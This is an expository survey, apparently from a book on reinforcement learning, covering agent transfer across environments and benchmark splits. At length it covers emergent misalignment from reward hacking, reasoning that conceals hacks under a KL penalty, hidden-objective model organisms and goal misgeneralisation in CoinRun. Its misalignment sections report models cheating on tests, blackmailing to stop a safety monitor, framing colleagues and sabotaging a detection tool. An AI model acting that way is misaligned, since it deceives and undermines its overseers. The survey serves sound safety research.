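An agent has to cope with a new interface as well as a new subject. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one text environment at a time and tested them in five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA requires answers found with a search engine. In TextCraft the agent crafts items from Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. These are the changes in score for the larger model, in points:

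| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the others. For the smaller model, the average gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points.

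Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to prior knowledge, observations and actions. Agents trained on other tasks nearly always improved on TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little knowledge of the world, but hardly any improved much on SearchQA, which needs a lot. Observations matter because an agent has to find the useful part of them. SearchQA and WebShop both return structured pages of results. On WebShop, an agent trained on SearchQA had learned to search for a few key details, whereas the untrained model pasted the entire shopping instruction into the search box. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, with WebShop training adding only 2 points on SearchQA.

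Agents have trouble when they must know which actions a task allows. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent learns nothing from a wrong guess. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step. Xi and colleagues think the 7-billion-parameter agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 because the agent had come to rely on this list.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the smaller model had the same list in training and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The effect had the same direction for both models in 14 of the 20 pairs of different environments. The environments also differ in several ways at once. TextCraft and ALFWorld are alike on all five properties that the study tabulates, including strict checking of commands and sparse rewards, yet transfer into TextCraft was positive in all eight cases and into ALFWorld in only three.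 One remaining difference is that TextCraft has three kinds of action and ALFWorld has thirteen. Finding out which property reduces transfer would require changing one at a time, for example by hiding BabyAI's list of actions.

### Training in several environments

The obvious remedy is to train in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. Usually it learned the second without forgetting much of the first. For example, after training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and lost only 0.2 points on WebShop. Exceptions included ALFWorld followed by BabyAI, after which it scored 13 points lower on BabyAI than with BabyAI training alone. Training on all five environments, mixed or in sequence,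 gave good results in all five.

But an agent trained in five environments and tested in the same five has not met anything new. Agents trained in two environments, one after the other, are more informative because three environments remain unseen. Averaged over all the pairs, the published scores imply a gain of 3.8 points in unseen environments, hardly more than the 3.4 from training in one. The order sometimes mattered a lot. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. On this evidence, a second environment mainly adds another place where the agent performs well, though training in hundreds might have a different effect.

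Yin and colleagues got a similar result from mixing tasks. They trained a Qwen model on half mathematics and half chat, with one reward model for both, and it kept its mathematical gains and reached 54.0 on AlpacaEval. A developer who knows the target tasks is safest including them in the training, which removes the need to rely on transfer.

### Held-out questions from the same benchmark

Papers on reward training often report results on questions the model has not seen, but these usually come from the same benchmark as the training questions, so they are a weaker test of transfer than they may appear. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference it makes to keep the test questions out of training. It compares one copy of a model trained on the benchmark's training questions with another trained directly on its test questions. The difference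 between their scores on the test questions is the Oracle Performance Gap. If the first copy scores 78 and the second scores 80 (invented figures), the gap is 2 points.

One study found that, with current methods and benchmarks, models trained on the test questions themselves score barely higher than models trained on separate questions of the same kind. This is partly good news, because the models trained on separate questions have learned something that works on unseen ones and have not merely memorised answers. But it also means that these benchmarks can do little to distinguish methods that generalise well from methods that generalise badly.

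Neither score involves a new kind of question either. A random split gives both parts the same topics, format and mix of difficulty, so in the earlier notation, the training and test problems come from the same distribution $\mathcal{P}$. The split shows whether the training set was large enough to represent $\mathcal{P}$, but a gap of zero between the two scores is compatible with any result under a different distribution. When Chen and colleagues changed the distribution, difficulty or assumptions of the questions, methods with strong benchmark scores struggled.

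Tasks can be difficult in different ways, however. In the agent study, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent after it trained only on easy ones. Easy and hard tasks there share one shop and the same two actions, searching and clicking, so an agent that has learned to use the shop can apply that skill to both. A harder mathematics problem may instead require an idea that no easy problem contains.

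### Broad and narrow transfer

Part of the conflict between these findings is about measurement. Hu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with a checker and tested it on MBPP. The model's score fell from 56.1 to 39.5 in Hu and colleagues' experiment and rose from 51.4 to 56.6 in Yin and colleagues'. Neither paper reports repeating the run with another seed, and the two experiments used different algorithms, training problems and test procedures. Until somebody matches these, as Slough and Tyson require, the disagreement is weak evidence about how far mathematics training transfers.

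Much of the rest makes sense if reward training has two effects. It strengthens general habits, such as working step by step and finishing with a readable answer, which help wherever the model already has the necessary knowledge. It also teaches skills specific to the training tasks, such as writing short search queries, which help only on tasks that need them. A raw base model has a lot to gain from better habits, so its gains look broad, as they did for Yin and colleagues' Qwen models. Hu and colleagues' main model had already learned to reason from R1, and the agents had already been instruction-tuned, so they had less to gain from better habits and improved mostly on tasks similar to the training tasks.

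Results from a longer training run by Hu and colleagues fit this account. The gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the change on other tasks went from −0.3 to −1.5. The account is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies trained a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same tasks and compared how far the gains spread.

A developer can estimate the general part beforehand by testing the untrained model with good prompts. Chandak and colleagues argue that reward training should at least beat a base model given worked examples or told to reason step by step, since neither requires training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a more thorough method, which gives every model a short round of reward training on the test's kind of task before comparing them, so that familiarity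 with the task counts for less. If a mathematics-trained model still leads a comparison model on legal questions after both have had this practice, the mathematics training probably taught it more than a better way of answering. In the controlled runs so far, mathematics-trained models had hardly any lead in law.

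## Reward hacking and wider misalignment in different training set-ups

A model that has learned to cheat on programming tests might only cheat on tests, or it might also start lying to users and undermining the people who oversee it. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts its discovery in 2025, when researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to requests for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Training on harmless examples can also cause it. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models fine-tuned on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking in small tasks such as writing poems. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1,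 then fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

In both experiments, the models imitated answers that the researchers supplied. In reward training, a model has to try a hack itself before it can be rewarded for it, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of reward training.

### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2025, Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with rewards in real coding environments used to develop Claude. When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on all of Anthropic's misalignment tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*.

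The researchers gave the model information about the hacks either in the prompt or through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training the model on thousands of invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that contain the information. Researchers write these documents themselves or have another model write them. After this training, the model has the information without needing it in the prompt, much as if its original training data had described reward hacking.

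The average score that later studies borrowed combines six tests. In three, the model answers questions about its goals, about topics such as self-preservation, and about the everyday matters used in the 2025 discovery. The other three give the model a chance to act. In one of these, described in CyberScoop's *Claude breaks bad if you teach it to cheat*, hackers send a customer-service agent a coded message offering to free it from its restrictions if it lets them into the system. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes its own versions of the remaining two. In the first, the model learns that a system for detecting misalignment is about to start running, and it has material it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the launch. In the second, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent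 the offence.

Whether a model has failed such a test is partly a matter of judgement. In CyberScoop's example, the model turned the hackers down, but only after weighing the opportunity to remove its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught. Other behaviour was less ambiguous. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the model was asked to help with the code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

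Anthropic also tried to prevent the effect. Ordinary training on human feedback only partly worked, because the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Stopping the hacking, safety training on more diverse situations, and inoculation prompting worked better. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A model trained this way still hacks, but it showed far less misalignment elsewhere, whereas strict warnings against hacking made the misalignment worse. The Decoder gives the usual explanation that a model with permission to hack does not learn to associate hacking with wrongdoing. Anthropic says it already uses the method in training Claude. If this explanation is right, the wording of the training prompt strongly affects how much wider misalignment hacking causes, so two set-ups that teach the same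 hacks can produce very different models.

### An open reproduction

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment exactly, because the model, the environments and much of the procedure are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it from open parts at the UK AI Security Institute. They used two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's open reasoning models, GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). The tasks were very hard problems from programming competitions, and the checks had three loopholes. For comparison, they also ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

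When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs. In the other version, the team trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, gave it ordinary instruction-following training, and then ran the reward training twice with no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for the four runs in which a model learned to hack.

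| Run | Average score | Everyday questions | Questions on alignment | Stopping the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

A model that frames a colleague in 65 per cent of attempts is plainly misaligned in that situation. But this one test accounts for most of the total in three of the four runs, and scores on the two sets of questions stayed low. The 7-billion-parameter model also drifted towards misalignment in the comparison run with closed loopholes, which weakens its result further. Only the larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison version.

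Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, because the original judge treated "I do not have goals" as a bad answer and because most open models could not decode the hackers' message. Yet they still divided the sum of the four remaining scores by six to get each published average. Dividing by four would raise the highest average from 12.8 to about 19 per cent. They also replaced the judges with a stricter one that ignores confused or garbled answers. This was sensible for small models, but it means the scores are no longer comparable with Anthropic's, so part of the gap between the studies could come from differences in measurement. This comparison, too, fails to meet Slough and Tyson's requirement that measures match.

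With hints in the prompt instead of documents, the most misaligned runs averaged between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored about the same in two runs that differed in one setting, and it framed a colleague in 18 per cent of attempts in both. In reply to a reader, the team said that this model had not learned to hack under one of those settings, but an appendix reports similar hacking rates under both. If the reply is correct, hacking can hardly explain the model's score.

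The documents alone, before any reward training, significantly raised the average score in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, though not in the two smaller models. Anthropic had reported no such rise. Dilution may explain the difference, since the Institute trained its models only on synthetic documents at this stage. According to Jose and Stastny, Anthropic avoided the rise only with one particular set of documents, mixed with enough ordinary text that 1 per cent of the material described reward hacking. But Jose and Stastny tried several mixtures with their own documents and could not eliminate the rise, so dilution may not fully explain the difference.

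Inoculation prompting did not clearly work either. Across six versions of the prompt, the most misalignment on the two strongest tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But each version was run only once and the rates were low, and the team agreed with a reader that the results show little. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, raised its average by only about 4 points, which suggests that the Olmo models may not be very prone to emergent misalignment however it is induced.

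### The KL penalty

The setting that differed between those two Olmo runs was the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues used for overoptimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the aim of training with the penalty as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

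where $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, often the version from before reward training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and at zero there is none. In practice, software often estimates the penalty one token at a time, as

$$\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

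Suppose the model now writes a certain word with probability 0.5, while the reference model would have written it with probability 0.05. With $\beta=0.02$, the penalty for that word is $0.02\times\ln 10\approx 0.046$. The penalty is zero for a word that is equally likely under both models.

Developers penalise a model for departing from a reference model, to keep it from exploiting errors in its reward model and to keep its writing readable. The penalty also applies to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Golechha and colleagues noticed that Olmo 32B, trained without the penalty, reasoned openly about the hack and then used it. Trained with the penalty, it wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly and then used the hack. In a follow-up from June 2026, *Preliminary investigation*, the same team at UK AISI found this pattern with all three seeds they tried. They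 think that the hack earns its reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, but that mentioning it moves the model further from the reference model's usual output and so increases the penalty. When they applied the penalty only to the code and not to the reasoning, the mismatch between reasoning and behaviour fell by about half, as expected if this explanation is right.

Models that reasoned openly about the hack had about three times the misalignment rate of those that hid it. The team suggests that a model which hacks without thinking about it has only memorised a trick, whereas one which reasons about how to cheat learns something more general. But the difference may partly come from the tests, some of which look for misaligned reasoning. A model that doesn't write down its reasons for hacking may not write down its reasons for other misbehaviour either.

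The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, may therefore change how far misalignment spreads, though many papers mention it only among their technical details. It isn't publicly known whether the leading companies use the penalty in production. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that several widely used programs for training language models compute the penalty's effect incorrectly, so the same published value of $\beta$ may not mean the same thing in two studies.

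### Hacking without hints

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), gave their models no information about hacks at all. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes, and let the models find these for themselves. Most earlier studies had between one and three hacks that always worked. Here the models needed more than a handful, and the right one depended on the task. (The two researchers designed one environment so that no single hack would work everywhere, and both models found one that did.)

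Both GPT-OSS and Kimi came to hack their rewards frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, while Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat. The hacking carried over unevenly to new environments, including a chess test that rewards cheating. In some unfamiliar environments, the models tried the first hack they came up with and then gave up, even where the reward was easy to exploit.

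Apart from reward hacking, the models' behaviour barely changed. Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests before and after training. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes tried to stop the monitor, both before and after training. Misaligned answers to the everyday questions stayed at around 1 per cent. Petri's test conversations showed no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause wider misalignment by adding a prompt, partway through training, that called reward hacking a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. Reward hacking fell and then recovered, but the misalignment scores did not change.

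| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A pretrained model of its own | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B) and GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Synthetic documents | In one version | In one version, undiluted | None |
| Prompts | Described the hacks in the other version | Described the hacks and forbade them in the other version | No hints; a late warning in an extra run |
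| Environments | Real ones from Claude's development | Competition problems with three loopholes | Varied coding tasks with many loopholes |
| KL penalty | Production practice not public | From 0 to 0.1 with prompts; none with documents | None |
| Reward hacking | Learned | Learned in many runs | Learned by both models |
| Wider misalignment | Rose on every test | Inconsistent | Near zero |

The Institute also accidentally combined documents and prompts because of a faulty configuration. This produced its highest average misalignment, 14.8 per cent for Olmo 7B, but GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned.

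### A clearer effect in Llama

By the middle of 2026, the effect looked strong at Anthropic and weak or absent everywhere else. In September, Jose and Stastny reported training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps on just 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt described two kinds of hack. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. With an inoculation prompt, the model hacked just as much but scored about the same on misalignment as a model that had never hacked. Both of Anthropic's main findings therefore held in direction for an open model from another company.

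The size of the effect is harder to compare. Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores, eight of them from Petri. They chose those eight from 38 partly because the scores distinguished between models, and choosing scores this way tends to make differences look larger.

They also tested whether training on documents could have the same effect as an inoculation prompt. Before reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. After reward training, it was *more* misaligned than the models trained without the documents. The four runs with documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without had scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and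 five puts the four highest scores in the group with documents, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The documents did steer later learning in a different experiment, where they linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one. Llama had presumably learned long before that cheating is bad, and the documents changed its statements about cheating more than its associations with cheating.

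### Competing explanations

Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether GPT-OSS and Kimi can become broadly misaligned by fine-tuning both on insecure code, and both became emergently misaligned. Golechha and colleagues also got a little misalignment from the smaller GPT-OSS model with reward training. The models may still respond differently when they learn from their own answers. Golechha and colleagues suspect that open models have a weaker sense of themselves as a particular assistant, or associate reward hacking less firmly with wrongdoing than Claude does. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post proposed that models already trained to reason at length are less susceptible. The later result fits this, since Llama-3.3 is not a reasoning model while GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 are, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

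Model family affects whether a model takes up reward hacking in the first place. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, describes attempts to use reward training to teach Qwen 3 models to hack, which hardly worked unless the prompt asked for hacks. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B were about equally able to hack, each finding about 35 per cent of the hacks when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. Because these models learned to hack from examples, the figures don't show how the families would differ under reward training.

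Model family does not determine the result either. GPT-OSS-120B never learned to hack in the Institute's environments, even after reading thousands of documents about hacks, but it found its first hacks easily and without help in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. In the terms of Steel's comparative process tracing, the chain from loophole to hacking to wider misalignment broke at the first link in the Institute's set-up and at the second in Yudelson and Ivanov's, where the model hacked but did not become more widely misaligned.

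The variety of hacks might explain why reward hacking leads to wider misalignment in some set-ups and not others, but there are arguments for an effect in either direction. Golechha and colleagues supposed that a model trained on three easily memorised hacks learns only those hacks, while a wide range would teach it a general tendency to cheat and so cause more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wide range and found no misalignment. They then considered the reverse, that a few hacks make a model into "a reward hacker" while many just add to the hacks it knows. They doubt this too, because Anthropic's environments, where misalignment did appear, were probably at least as varied as theirs. Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that two kinds of hack can be enough to produce misalignment, so wide variety isn't required, though it may still matter in combination with something else.

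Yudelson and Ivanov trained almost entirely on software tasks, and their models hacked more on those tasks than on others. This can't be the decisive difference, since the other studies also trained on code. They also admit that their training may have been too short or badly tuned, especially for Kimi. But Llama needed only 24 steps, and GPT-OSS was hacking reliably. They used no KL penalty, so the kind of hidden reasoning the Institute found is an unlikely cause. GPT-OSS wrote openly about cheating and did not become misaligned, which counts against the idea that open reasoning about hacks is enough to spread misalignment.

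The most promising difference is that Yudelson and Ivanov never told their models about the hacks beforehand. In every experiment that produced wider misalignment, documents or prompts had introduced the hacks, often as something to avoid. A model that has read about reward hacking and then does it may learn that it is the kind of model that cheats, whereas one that finds a loophole by trial and error may learn only that the move works. Yudelson and Ivanov point out that documents are not necessary, because prompts alone also produced wider misalignment at Anthropic and, to some extent, at the Institute.

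Their late warning that hacking was wrong was strongly worded and had no effect, which is some evidence against this explanation. But by then the model had already learned to hack, and its reasoning never mentioned the warning. A better test would be to train GPT-OSS-120B in the same environments, with and without a description of the hacks from the first step. None of these studies did this.

The tests may also have missed misalignment that was present. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python text, which resembled the insecure examples, the rate was 25 per cent. They call this conditional misalignment. A reader suggested that Yudelson and Ivanov's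 models might have it, and that prompts closer to those used in training could reveal it.

This would also weaken the case for inoculation prompting. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but still present when the models learned from their own answers, as they do in reward training. All these experiments used fine-tuning rather than rewards. Still, Anthropic found a similar split between behaviour in conversation and in programming after training on human feedback, so a low misalignment score on general questions is weak evidence of how a model behaves in situations like its training.

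Selective reporting could also distort the published evidence. One comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post claims that, before Anthropic's paper, several groups had privately tried to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack, and did not publish because they failed. The comment gives no names, numbers or descriptions of the experiments, so these attempts cannot be counted as negative results. If the claim is true, the published studies exaggerate how often the effect occurs. They would still show that it can occur, but estimates of its likelihood in a new training run would need to account for the unpublished failures.

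### Research models and their targets

Researchers call a deliberately misaligned model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Golechha and colleagues want such a model to be cheap to make and to show behaviour that is likely to arise in future AI systems and would be catastrophic if it did. They also want findings about the model to hold for those systems. Biologists who study mice can also examine people, but nobody can examine a future AI system, so extrapolating to one is predictive in Khosrowi's sense.

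The Institute's team instead proposes using a plausible training history, meaning that the research model should become misaligned in a way that the target might too. If the two histories are roughly alike, the team expects the models' internal representations to be roughly alike as well. Anthropic's experiment does well by this criterion because its coding environments were real, and texts about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's training data or may already have done so.

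Such models allow experiments that a finished commercial product does not. Researchers can close the loopholes or change one sentence of the prompt, then repeat the training and compare the results. They learned in this way that a warning can do harm. A research model can also be used to test inspection methods, because its hidden objective is already known. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this. Four teams of people had earlier tried to uncover the hidden objective of the original version. An inspection method that fails on this model has a demonstrable weakness, regardless of how the model was made. Success is less informative, because an objective that researchers instilled deliberately may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.

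The word "roughly" makes the criterion too loose. In all the reward-training experiments above, a model learns to cheat on programming tasks, yet the results range from almost no wider misalignment to a great deal. The training histories therefore have to match in whatever factors change the effect, and nobody yet knows which of the candidates do. The Institute's team lists several ways in which its own training departs from commercial practice, including the undiluted documents, a short stage of instruction training and the lack of any training in reasoning or character. Matching models by their behaviour instead of their histories is not enough either. Jose and Stastny's document-trained model seemed to approve sincerely of reward hacking, and anyone who judged it by its answers would have predicted the wrong result of the next round of training.

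Even Anthropic's model had help from documents or prompts in finding the hacks, and this difference from an ordinary Claude may be decisive. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks without such help. A production model that never learns to hack would not reach the stage at which misalignment spread, while one that discovers hacks unaided would resemble Yudelson and Ivanov's models more than Anthropic's. A developer can check some of this by looking for loopholes in the environments, checking how the prompts describe them, and counting how often the model exploits them. But those checks cover only current models. A more capable model may find hacks that its predecessors missed and draw broader lessons from them, and Yudelson and Ivanov regard their near-zero result as almost no evidence against that possibility.

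## From game-playing agents to language models

One of the most famous examples of reward training gone wrong comes from a small agent that learned a simple video game from scratch. Papers on language models still cite it as a warning. The two kinds of system have little in common except that both were trained with rewards, so this is about as far as anyone extends a result from one kind of system to another.

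### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. The character starts at the far left of each level, a coin lies at the far right, and touching an obstacle on the way is fatal. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates as many levels as needed.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels until it reliably reached the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right earned the same reward as looking for the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

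The raw scores can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that the trained agent still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where the coin had been moved. When it missed the coin, it kept going right. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of them, because a character that runs right often hits the coin in passing. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

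"Run right" is a guess about what the agent learned. The coin had also always been next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through each of the 114 times it got there. However, the same reward had produced a different substitute for the coin in the critic, a second network that the algorithm trains to estimate how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them.

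When only 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed it far less often, and more such levels helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.5 per cent of those levels, it loses only $0.02\times 0.445\approx 0.9$ per cent of the available reward in this mixture. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another remedy. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

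The same kind of variation worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't infer how much variety one game needs from how much was enough in another.

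### Lost skill and misdirected skill

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a loss of skill, as when an agent gets stuck or runs into enemies. Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can bring about bad outcomes that take skill to reach, while an incompetent one does harm only by accident.

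To tell the two failures apart, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, which is the record of what the agent did:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

On the left, the agent pursues some goal $R$, and on the right it follows a fixed rule $d$ that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The $\eta$ terms are the prior probabilities of the goals and rules. If the reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is the larger number, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random. The sums quickly become intractable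 in larger environments, so experiments with language models have to rely on rougher signs of skill.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from specification gaming, in which the reward is faulty. In a boat-racing game, the agent earned points for picking up power-ups, so it went in circles collecting them and never finished the race. It scored well on its reward, and a better reward could have fixed the problem. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent scored badly on it once the coin moved. Language models also game specifications, as their cheating on programming tests shows. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for this outside training as well, in eight settings, only three of which involve programming.

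### What the reward leaves open

The case for applying CoinRun's lesson to language models rests on a simple fact about rewards. Let $R$ reward getting the coin and $R'$ reward reaching the right-hand end. If the two agree on everything that can happen in training, then in the notation used earlier

$$J_R(\theta)=J_{R'}(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

The training would have produced the same agent whichever goal the designers wanted. When the two goals require different actions, the agent's behavior depends on the network, the algorithm and the starting parameters. The same argument applies to larger systems and to systems that don't play games.

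Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for a system to learn a substitute for the intended goal. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and the substitute must go together with the reward in training but not afterwards. They expect both conditions to be common in realistic tasks. A system might still learn the intended goal when both hold, but a substitute has an advantage if it is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. In their game Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earned a reward, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests after training, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

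DeepMind (2022) argued that goal misgeneralisation can occur in any learning system, including a language model that learns a task from a few examples. It illustrated this with another small agent, which had learned to visit spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert, even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

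The wrong goal can survive even if training contains a few cases that reveal it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training only approximately maximises the average reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that ignoring the coin fails in one level out of 10,000. This lowers the average reward by 0.01 per cent, which ordinary training may never correct. The paper instead proposes minimising the worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level, which doesn't depend on how rare that level is. In the paper's grid worlds, existing methods based on regret resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary randomisation did, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

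### What the reward reinforces

The case against starts with the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not give the agent a goal. An agent that earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin has probably just been processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations.

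Turner argued against people who expected trained systems to value reward itself. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He thought training was unlikely to produce one, because early in training an agent has no thoughts about reward to reinforce.

Turner agrees that rewards leave open which goal an agent learns, and his argument relies on this. He points out that if the target is the only red object in training, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects, so an agent that seeks reward has no advantage. But if rewards strengthen what is already there, the result depends heavily on where the system starts. CoinRun's agent started from random parameters and could easily stumble on running right. A language model already has concepts of questions, correct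 answers and examinations. On this view, the agent's habit of running right is very weak evidence about the goals a language model would acquire. Turner limited the essay to one class of algorithms, model-free policy gradients, and wrote that he had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change things.

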